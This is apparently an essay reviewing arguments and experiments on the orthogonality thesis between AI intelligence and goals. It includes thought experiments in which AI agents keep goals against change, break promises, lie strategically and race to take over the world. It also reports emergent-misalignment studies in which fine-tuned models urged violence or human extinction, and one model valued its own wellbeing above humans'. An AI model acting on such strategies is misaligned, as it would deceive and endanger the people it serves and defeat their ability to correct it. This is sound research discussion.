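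In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) gives a reason to expect that intelligence tends to bring moral motivation. He suggests that learning how the world works and learning to respond well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove an AI's sensitivity to ethics without damaging its intelligence.

Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Infants have to rely on their senses and on other people before they can check whether either is reliable, because a child who waited for proof would never learn anything. By their second year, they will try to help a stranger struggling with a task, without any reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures question adults' rules they consider harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds solve problems alone about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. Railton attributes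 much of what people achieve later to their readiness to cooperate, which makes language and shared knowledge possible.

He also cites evidence that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. He concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he argues that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is much easier than building one, and that building one is closer to what AI researchers ultimately want.

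This is evidence about how one species becomes intelligent. Psychopathy might impair foresight because of how human brains develop, and a machine needn't develop that way. Cooperation also doesn't require concern for everyone. Railton imagines self-driving cars that learn faster because they share their data. Cars built by one company could do that because the company programmed them to, and a million copies of a paperclip maximiser could share everything they knew because they all had the same goal. The copies would also cooperate with people for as long as doing so helped them make paperclips. Railton thinks superintelligent machines should see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but that depends on how much we could still contribute.

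Dung replies to Railton, as he does to others, that moral understanding isn't moral motivation. This doesn't fully answer Railton, because what he means by sensitivity to ethics includes responding appropriately, not just knowing the right answers. If a system has to be disposed to cooperate in order to learn, it will have something like a moral motive while it is learning. It is harder to say whether it would keep that motive once it had learned enough to manage without us.

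Dung recognises that Railton doesn't say morality is the only possible result. If intelligence just has a strong tendency to bring morality, the orthogonality thesis is still true, though an immoral superintelligence is less likely. If removing moral sensitivity always made a system worse at planning, the strong form would be false, because an agent without it would need extra resources to do as well. The weak form would also be false only if nothing could be highly intelligent without being moral, and Railton's evidence is far from establishing that.

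### Choosing ends as part of intelligence

Critics can also reject the definition of intelligence that makes the thesis plausible. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are valuable. The paper suggests that intelligence could include the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing, as well as skill at achieving them. An agent with that ability could judge an assigned goal for itself and perhaps refuse it.

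Like Waser's definition, this one changes which systems count as intelligent without changing what they can do. Even a paperclip maximiser might qualify, since an agent, like the amoral professor, can be an excellent judge of which goals are worthwhile and still pursue a different one.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present the choice of definition as a choice between building machines that are completely subservient and building machines that can help us decide what is worth doing. That choice makes sense only if engineers could build both kinds, so their proposal fits well with the orthogonality thesis. The proposal could lower the odds of an immoral superintelligence if developers adopted it and managed to build machines that acted on good judgements. It could also raise those odds, because machines that are free to reject their makers' goals could reject good goals as well as bad ones.

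### Where reflection might lead

Reflection might leave every goal unchanged, lead every superintelligence to the same morality, or do something in between. Häggström relays Armstrong's suggestion to picture an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. Some goals are resting places, where the point stops moving. If the Tall Order is true, there may be only one resting place, the goal that morality prescribes. Armstrong associates the orthogonality thesis with the opposite extreme, in which most goals are resting places.

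If reflection could lead a superintelligence to only a few dozen stable goals, some kind and some terrible, designers couldn't give it just any lasting goal. But they could try to start it close enough to a good one that reflection would lead it there. Intelligence still wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, and a paperclip maximiser might be possible for a short time.

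## Testing whether some goals cost capability or fail to last

An agent's goal might change for reasons unrelated to morality, either because the agent would benefit from wanting something else or because the goal stopped making sense as the agent learned more about the world. The agent might also keep its goal but lose to rivals whose goals take fewer resources to pursue. Some of these possibilities threaten the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake can get them as efficiently as a mind that someone pays to get them.

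### Gandhi's pill

Many arguments about AI assume that a powerful agent will hold on to its final goal. Arbital defends this with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he can reason as follows:

1. If I take the pill, I will want to murder people.
2. I will then murder some, so more people will die.
3. I think that would be bad.
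4. So I won't take the pill.

Gandhi makes the judgement in step 3 with the values he has now. A paperclip maximiser would use its present goal in the same way if it considered rewriting itself to promote the welfare of sapient life. Let $U$ be an agent's present goal and $U'$ a proposed replacement. The agent should switch only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{future self pursues } U'\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{future self pursues } U\,]$$

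Both sides of the comparison use $U$ to measure success. Suppose the maximiser expects a million paperclips if its future self wants paperclips, and ten thousand if its future self wants everyone to flourish. It will keep its goal because it expects that to produce more paperclips.

Beliefs change all the time, even though an agent seems to have the same reason to protect them as it has to protect its goals. A woman who thinks the sky is green won't take a pill that makes her think it is blue, because she would expect to end up with a false belief. Arbital argues that if she gives blue even a small chance, she still has a reason to look up and correct herself. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to consult an instrument that might change what it wants, because it wouldn't expect more paperclips as a result.

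In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Anton Geraschenko says Gandhi's reasoning shows that an agent will try to keep its preferences, but not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that preserved circular preferences, for example, would keep losing money to traders.

Gandhi also knows exactly what the pill does, but an agent that learns for years may change in thousands of small ways, none of which looks like a new goal. If each of 1,000 revisions preserved 99.9 per cent of the weight the agent gave to its original goal, only about 37 per cent of that weight would remain. The agent would want to prevent this, but it could do so only if it noticed the changes.

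Some researchers have tried to design "tiling agents", which provably build successors with the same goal. According to Arbital, by early 2017 they had mathematical designs for agents that could reason about themselves and keep any utility function the designer chose. The computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agent considered. If it were exactly $2^{2^{n}}$ steps, a statement of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of size 10 more than $10^{308}$. These designs support the weak form of the thesis, because reflection doesn't push the agents towards any particular goal, but they don't establish the strong form, because nobody can run them.

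### Bostrom's four exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals but describes four situations in which they might not.

An agent may want to impress others who can see its goals. If potential partners don't trust it to keep its side of a bargain, it could make keeping its word a final goal and let them verify the change. Others may have preferences about the agent's goals, and it could try to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

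An agent's final goal may be about its own goals. For example, someone who wants above all to become a compassionate person has a reason to acquire new final goals, because that is how they would carry out the original one.

Finally, storing a goal uses resources. Suppose part of a paperclip maximiser's utility function covers a situation with a one in a million chance of arising. If the situation arose, having that part would yield 1,000 extra paperclips, so the expected benefit is a thousandth of a paperclip. If the resources used to store that part could make more paperclips than that, the agent should delete it.

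In each situation, the goal has some effect besides guiding the agent's own actions. Someone else sees it or cares about it, the agent's present goal refers to it, or it takes up space. Without such an effect, an agent that understands itself has no reason to want a different goal. These exceptions concern how long agents keep their goals, so they don't refute the weak form of the thesis.

### Trading away paperclips

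Miller and colleagues develop the exception about trust. They think an AGI will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old one better, cares how others treat it, and can let them see at least part of the new function.

In one thought experiment, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she plays "Nice". If she does, the AGI can make 100 paperclips, but rewarding her would leave it with only 80. Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI therefore does better by breaking its promise. Alice foresees this and plays "Mean", so the AGI gets nothing.

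Now suppose the AGI visibly rewrites its utility function to subtract 50 points for a broken promise. If Alice plays Nice, keeping the promise scores 80 and breaking it scores 100 − 50 = 50. Alice can see that the AGI will keep its promise, so she plays Nice. The AGI makes 80 paperclips instead of none, so a pure paperclip maximiser has good reason to change its own goal.

But honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals weakness. If the AGI loses 100 paperclips when the castle is destroyed and 30 when the fields are raided, an honest AGI loses 50 on average,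 while a known liar always loses 30. An AGI that faced this attacker and also traded with Alice would want a more complicated rule than "always tell the truth".

A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could change its goals so that it visibly hates green paperclips. Its enemies might then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

An AI can lose its original goal even if each change it makes is an improvement by the goal it holds at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that ally by adopting a shared goal, which gives half weight to each product. The allies then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each product, while surrender would mean 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war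 scores 100 and surrender scores 150, so both allies surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it agreed to every step. To avoid this, its first change should have included a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. However, allies have less reason to trust a goal with such conditions attached.

The pressure is greatest where many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, don't cooperate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Let $p$ be the share of an AGI's utility function devoted to influencing others, for example by making the AGI a loyal ally. If a higher $p$ always brings more resources, the survivors will have a $p$ close to 1, and paperclips will hardly matter to them. They might all end up with nearly the same utility function. Or there might be no single best one, since aggression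 may work better among passive AGIs and passivity among aggressive ones.

These cases count only against the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment, and they threaten even that claim less than they seem to. An AGI can still have paperclips as its only goal when it meets Alice, though it will be worse off for it, and in the harshest environment it won't survive long. Its goal doesn't make it worse at thinking. The losses come from how others treat it, so they count against the strong form only if that form covers success as well as thought. An agent might also keep its promises without needing a new goal. If Alice can read the AGI's code, and the AGI chooses a whole policy knowing that she will, it might keep its promise because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues mention that different decision theories may matter here, but don't pursue this.

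### Is 95 per cent efficient enough?

Other challenges do concern thought. Whether a paperclip maximiser could pass Yudkowsky's 95 per cent test, or Christiano's stricter test, which requires the gap to close, depends on how the handicap of wanting paperclips grows as the agent becomes more capable.

Suppose an agent with 100 units of computation needs 30 of them to maintain its goal of making paperclips. If that overhead is fixed, a successor with 10,000 units still needs only 30, so it is 99.7 per cent efficient and passes both tests. If the overhead is always 30 per cent, the successor is only 70 per cent efficient and fails both.

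Christiano describes ways in which some goals could reduce a mind's capability by a constant fraction. A powerful mind might contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the mind's overall goal. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep suppressing these processes, while a mind that wanted only to expand its influence might save that effort by letting the competition among them change its character.

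Christiano also worries that useful learning algorithms may work naturally on sense data, such as camera images, and that redirecting them to the outside world may use a constant share of an agent's resources. Arbital reports a more serious version of this worry. A powerful agent that retrains parts of itself has to check how well those parts are working. It can check whether a camera shows paperclips, but may have no independent way to check whether the paperclips are real. In that case, only goals about sense data might remain stable, and the agent would end up wanting certain images. Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but he gives it significant probability.

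Complicated goals would also reduce a mind's capability more than simple ones if, as Christiano suggests, a goal has to be built into the mind's general-purpose behaviour. A description of the goal that takes up only a billionth of the mind's storage can't shape every small part of the mind. A designer could shorten a goal by telling the agent to want "whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that might take longer to describe than the simplest goals.

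To see how much such losses would matter, Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of about two in either direction. If one is on average only a fraction $e$ as productive as the other, its chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $e = 0.95$ the chance is 48 per cent, as Christiano says. The same formula gives 24 per cent for $e = 0.5$ and about 1 per cent for $e = 0.1$. He calls a 5 per cent loss regrettable but far from catastrophic, though the disadvantage becomes more important if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. He adds that people can easily convince themselves that a method is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent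 as effective.

If Christiano's worries are right, the strong form is false. He is also less than 99 per cent sure of a weaker version that ignores efficiency. But a failure of orthogonality wouldn't be a reason to expect AI to be kind automatically. He thinks most plausible failures would be bad news, because human values are more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that an efficient AI can't have. For example, a superintelligence that could want only certain sensor readings would have no use for us once it controlled the sensors.

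### Goals in an outdated picture of the world

A goal depends on concepts, which learning can change. Miller and colleagues mention an AGI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. Geraschenko asks whether a paperclip maximiser might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold paper together.

Jessica Taylor uses such cases in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, "diagonality", which holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Some parts of an agent are oblique, meaning that they change as intelligence increases but don't all end up in the same place.

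One of her arguments is that it is awkward to combine high intelligence with muddled preferences, or low intelligence with perfectly consistent ones. No real agent has enough computation to work out the exact best action in a complicated world, so real minds use shortcuts, and simpler minds tend to have muddled preferences. Greater intelligence tends to make preferences more consistent, partly because agents with muddled preferences lose money. This argument is plausible, but it rules out few of the goals that people argue about. Wanting only paperclips is as consistent as wanting only staples, and Taylor herself cites the apparent coherence of a paperclip maximiser as a reason to reject diagonality.

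Her argument from concepts is more troubling. She compares a change in an agent's picture of the world to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. Suppose you wanted to keep "the room behind the kitchen" warm, then discovered two such rooms. You could heat one or both, but your old goal doesn't determine which. If the new picture only added detail to the old one, an agent could translate its goal exactly. Taylor observes that physics hasn't developed that way, so some distortion is unavoidable. She expects the concept of a paperclip to seem most natural to minds of about human intelligence and increasingly artificial to much cleverer ones.

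This could threaten the strong form, because a paid agent can settle a doubtful case by asking what its employer will pay for, but an agent that simply wants paperclips has nobody to ask. It could write a precise physical description of a paperclip once and keep using it. That might take a fixed amount of effort, which would be tiny for a superintelligence. "Human flourishing" would be much harder to describe precisely, so here too the goals people most want to give an AI may cause the most trouble.

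A commenter replies that the weak form still holds, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to have any consistent goal stated in concepts that closely match reality. That seems right, and Taylor mainly argues against the strong form. If she is correct, some combinations of goal and intelligence are more natural than others, and an agent's values will probably change as it becomes more intelligent. In the discussion, she goes further and says she thinks nobody can align a superintelligence with the values people already have. Her main evidence is that the known ways of translating goals are unsatisfying. Another commenter fairly objects that this is weak evidence that no satisfactory way exists.

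### Why habits are cheaper than plans

The neatest agent designs separate the agent's model of the world, its goal and its planner. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that this separation has a drawback. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning lack these separate parts because training uses rewards to shape their behavior directly. These systems are less flexible, but developers often prefer them because they do much of their computation during training rather than when they act.

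One delivery program might compare 1,000 routes every morning, using one unit of computation per route, while another spends 20,000 units learning a habit and then one unit each morning using it. By the twenty-first morning, the second program has used less computation in total. But if the firm decides to minimise noise instead of fuel, the first program needs only a new scoring rule, while the second has to learn a new habit.

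This is a good reason to expect that an efficient AI's goal won be easy to replace, but it isn't a reason to doubt either form of the thesis. Training could produce a habit for saving fuel or one for reducing noise, and neither has to make the AI less efficient than the other. A commenter makes the same point, that the thesis doesn't require agents with different goals to share a design. He also expects such agents to end up knowing different things, like the two planners in the imaginary workshop. So a fair test of efficiency should measure each agent on tasks that serve its own goal.

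*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that intelligence can't feasibly be separated from values. It bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless possible effects are worth considering. If an action might change any of 100 things, there are $2^{100}$ possible results, or about $10^{30}$, and no computer could evaluate them all. Organisms don't have to, because evolution gave them shortcuts. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating whether it is poisonous. The paper says that language models acquire human values and knowledge together from human writing, which lets them focus on what is relevant, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

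A paperclip maximiser would need shortcuts, but training could give it some of its own, such as alarm at the sight of rust. A person paid to make paperclips would need the same shortcuts, so the frame problem doesn't put the maximiser at a disadvantage. The paper also argues that no computer could calculate a realistic utility function. If that ruled out paperclip maximisers, it would rule out maximisers of human welfare even more firmly, since welfare depends on many more things. The thesis doesn't require perfect maximisation, and a planner can be formidable while ignoring nearly all possible outcomes.

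The remaining claim is about how people build AI. If human writing is the only practical source of good shortcuts, every capable AI will learn much about what people value, though those values may not become its goals. The paper's conclusion that intelligence and goals are inseparable also fits poorly with its description of language models. According to the paper, their goals come from users' prompts. If those count as goals, a system that adopts whatever goal its user types in is hardly evidence for that conclusion.

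### Does selection favour intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open will outcompete agents that don't, though it doesn't predict that this will make AI kind. Its main idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who denies that self-preservation, gathering resources and becoming more capable are merely tools for achieving whatever an agent wants. Land argues that competition turns these tools into final goals, and that the goal that emerges is more intelligence.

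The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser is handicapped because it has to preserve the concept of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics, resist changes to its motives that would help it compete, and keep wanting paperclips after learning that this desire was an accident of training. The last requirement may not be a handicap. As one commenter points out, people know that their own values are accidents of evolution and still care about them.

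The standard reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and build up its computing power for now, because both will lead to more paperclips later. The essay accepts this but says it doesn't settle which agents survive.

Suppose two agents start with equal resources and could each grow by 10 per cent a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second spends enough on its final goal to reduce its growth to 9 per cent. The first has about 2.5 times the resources of the second after a century, and nearly 100 times after five centuries.

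A patient paperclip maximiser can avoid falling behind by making no paperclips until its rivals have gone. Until then, it will behave like an agent that wants growth for its own sake. But there are several circumstances in which this doesn't work:

- The goal can't wait. An agent that wants people to live well has to feed them every year.
- The competition never ends. The paperclip maximiser then reinvests for ever, and its goal makes no difference to the world.
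- Nobody can foresee which knowledge will be useful, so a curious agent may learn more than a calculating one.
- Others can see the goal. They may attack a paperclip maximiser before it stops waiting.
- Keeping the tools in their place takes effort, as with the self-spreading processes that Christiano describes.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if exploring only to make paperclips always worked less well than exploring out of curiosity, or if an agent always had to use some of its resources to police its own processes. The other circumstances matter only for predicting which agents survive. They also put an agent that cares for people at a greater disadvantage than one that wants paperclips, because the agent that cares for people has to start using its resources immediately.

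It isn't clear that competition favours intelligence either, because it rewards whatever spreads, and that may not be the most intelligent agent. A commenter points to ants, which have been very successful without being clever, and suggests that huge numbers of small AIs that copied themselves easily and mutated quickly might defeat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replies that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is true of ants, but thinking always uses energy, so an agent gains from more thinking only while the benefits outweigh the energy used.

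Humans provide some evidence for the essay, because their history suggests that goals can broaden as intelligence grows. People evolved to want status and to explore new places, and these desires have led them to build rockets and particle colliders. They have also invented birth control and founded monasteries, even though evolution favors traits that help people reproduce. But people still love sugar, as the essay acknowledges, and monks and engineers show that broader goals can differ greatly.

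The essay treats lock-in as the strongest objection. An AI with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might win before competition could remove it, and then prevent any rival from arising. The essay answers that the AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't foresee, so it would have to stay intelligent. In the discussion, the author adds that Rome and the British Empire didn't escape such pressures. But those empires had foreign rivals, and an AI that had eliminated its rivals would have none left. It would also have good reason to stay intelligent, because intelligence would help it make paperclips.

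Several commenters object that the essay argues against a claim nobody holds. They say that even the strong form is about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, and that of course competition makes some goals more likely than others. They are right about the thesis, but the essay argues against a forecast it calls "empirical orthogonality", which some people do infer from the thesis. Refuting that forecast would not refute the weak form, and it would refute the strong form only if the handicap remained in an agent with no rivals.

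The essay lists results that would count against its argument. One would be that models keep the exact goals they were trained on as they become more capable and their understanding of the world changes. Another would be that self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general desire for more options. A third would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Experimenters can start looking for all of these in present systems, but they can't yet test superintelligences against each other.

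## What experiments on trained models show

An experiment on trained models can support one version of the orthogonality thesis without bearing on the others. A single highly capable agent that pursues a particular goal is enough to support the weak form for that goal. Supporting the strong form would require training agents towards many different goals and finding that pursuing a goal for its own sake never made an agent worse at achieving it. A trend across existing models, such as larger models having kinder goals, bears only on the claim that capability and goals are statistically independent, which isn't the thesis.

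All these experiments require some way to tell what a model's goal is, and knowing its reward function isn't enough. If developers reward a chatbot whenever a user clicks a thumbs-up button, its goal might become getting clicks, pleasing users, or giving correct answers, or it might only pick up some phrases that people like. Any of these would earn about the same reward during training. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a situation where they lead to different behaviour, such as a conversation with a user who wants to hear something false.

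### Changing the reward

Dung argues that current AI research already gives some reason to think goals and ability are independent. In reinforcement learning, developers can replace the reward function and keep the training method. Since they can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, Dung concludes that the reward and the skill at earning it are independent. He says a critic could refute the thesis only by showing that having or learning some ability requires particular final goals.

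OpenAI described an early example in 2016, a video-game agent that collected rewards by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as its developers intended. The agent was very good at a pointless task, but only within that one game.

Dung infers goals from rewards by using a thin notion of a goal, in which ascribing a goal to a system just describes a pattern in its behaviour. By that standard, a program that reliably gets a high score has the goal of getting a high score. But we usually ascribe a final goal to an agent to predict what it will do in new circumstances, and a pattern that holds in one game may not hold elsewhere. If a programmer stopped the training and moved the rewards to another part of the game, the agent might keep circling in the old place.

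He also notes that rewards must not be too sparse. Suppose a program gets a reward only for completing ten steps in the right order, and before training it gets each step right one time in ten. It will succeed about once in ten billion attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A developer could reward each step instead, and the program would start learning after about ten attempts. But it might then come to value the steps, such as gathering resources, as well as the result. This could make some single-minded agents hard to build, even if they are possible in principle.

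Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could teach the broad real-world skill that a superintelligence would have. If only some rewards can, that skill would indirectly limit the agent's goals. He is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems that don't learn from rewards. This matters for language models, because they learn to predict human text before developers apply reinforcement learning. Changing the reward at the later stage doesn't change what they learned from the text.

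### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this effect "emergent misalignment".

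Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that Betley's team saw misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They give the misalignment rate as 20 per cent on eight questions the team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how broadly the model had changed.

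Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, had each model complete each one three times, and used another AI to score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

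The researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two were the largest model families in the study, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models they tried it on, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The medical-advice result is less surprising, since a test about harming people overlaps with bad medical advice.

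The most useful result for the orthogonality thesis is that a model can learn a skill before its other behaviour gets worse. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of its eventual skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40. At that point its other answers were still no worse than those of the model trained on secure code, but they became much worse soon afterwards. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate stages of GPT-4o's training, so they made each training step smaller. This preserved 97.7 per cent of the model's performance on the task and removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. So two models can have nearly the same skill and behave quite differently, at least when the skill is as narrow as writing insecure code.

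### Did general capability fall?

Domingues and colleagues measured broader skills. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 new models, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained to give bad medical advice couldn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. If $r$ is the rate of some bad behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score for the change is

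$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A model that behaved badly 20 per cent of the time before and 60 per cent afterwards would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The researchers also tested each model's knowledge, numerical reasoning and ability to follow instructions, and recorded how often its answers made sense. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
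|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Three of the models that clearly behaved worse also did slightly better on the capability tests, which is hard to explain if bad values make a model less able. But two models lost more than five points on those tests, and one of them had the largest shift in behavior, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability.

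The fall in coherence is a more general problem. Qwen3-8B improved on the capability tests but gave many more confused answers to other questions, which made it less useful as an assistant. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning. Training the same models on harmless answers to the same prompts could test this. If they lose as much coherence, bad values aren't responsible for the loss.

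Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, this team found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion.

The last row could mean that Qwen3.8-27B has unusually firm values, but the researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method may not have reached the parts of the model that mattered. It adjusted one important kind of component in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. As with AIXI-tl and the diamonds, failing to give one design a goal by one method is weak evidence about other designs.

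The capability tests also don't measure what the strong form requires. A model that solves a maths problem because a tester asks is in the same position as the planner who makes paperclips for the aliens' money. Its score shows that it still has the skill, but not that it could use the skill equally well to pursue a goal for its own sake.

### Harmful answers and harmful goals

It isn't clear that these models have goals. A model that advocates wiping out humanity may have no tendency to work towards it. One explanation that Domingues and colleagues list is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character, or persona, that the model had already learned. If so, the model may be answering as a villain would, without any lasting goal. To find out, an experimenter would have to give it tools and time, and see whether it steered towards harmful outcomes when its task didn't call for them.

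The experiments show that some values are hard to change separately. Fine-tuning that changed the code GPT-4o wrote also changed its answers about violence, although nobody had trained it to recommend violence. A developer who fine-tunes a model to alter one value may therefore alter several others. This is a problem for value loadability, the claim that a single method could give an AI whatever goal its users chose. It doesn't show that high capability requires any particular value.

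Earlier training also seems to affect which answers fine-tuning changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations recorded before fine-tuning (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt) could predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

### Preferences that become more alike

If earlier training matters so much, models that learn from similar text might end up with similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 language models. They used 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then gave each outcome $i$ an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$, chosen to fit the model's answers:

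$$\Pr(\text{the model picks } i \text{ over } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i-m_j}{\sqrt{v_i+v_j}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the same bell-curve function as in Christiano's race between two projects. If $i$ has an average utility 1 point higher than $j$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $i$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula described larger models' choices more accurately. Circular preferences, like those of the fruit buyer who kept losing money, were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. Models that scored better on MMLU, a test of knowledge, also had utilities more similar to each other's. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

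If these utilities were final goals, the trend would be evidence against the statistical independence claim. It wouldn't be evidence that intelligence leads to morality, since GPT-4o, measured by the same method, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The trend also doesn't show that capability causes the similarity. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes it. If so, the 23 models didn't arrive at similar utilities independently.

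### Are these preferences goals?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested in *Incoherent Values?* whether such preferences extend to slightly different cases. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote six variations on each, three with less of what made it attractive and three with more. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. A model fails if, for example, it chooses the fourth version over another statement 50 per cent of the time but chooses the fifth, which is better, over that statement only 48 per cent of the time.

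On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of these tests, and the best passed 80.1 per cent. Coherence didn't increase steadily with model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25, 54 and 41 per cent. With reasoning, they passed 58, 74 and 59 per cent, so the small model with reasoning did better than the large one without it.

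The test is harsh because a single small dip among six steps counts as failure. A model with an independent 8 per cent chance of slipping at each step would pass only about 61 per cent of the time, close to the actual average. But random slips can't fully explain the failures, which cluster by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68 per cent of the tests about life and species but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues therefore found less order than Mazeika's team described, though the models' choices still usually move in the right direction.

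*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models act to get what they say they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first measured the preferences of seven models and found them coherent. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Some prompts named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and others named one it had ranked low.

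AI judges that didn't know which outcome the prompt had promised preferred the work done for an outcome the models had ranked highly 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. Work that would fund something generally harmful won 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for which no outcome was promised. So the models responded to some consequences, but apparently not to their own rankings of ordinary ones.

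These results make it doubtful that Mazeika's utilities are final goals. An agent whose final goal is to reduce poverty should write a better essay when promised that doing so will reduce poverty, unless it doesn't believe the promise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* can't entirely exclude disbelief, because a model might realise that the sponsor is fictional. Choices with consequences may be more informative than opinions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from a model's choices between actions with uncertain outcomes describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states.

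### Training a model to have chosen preferences

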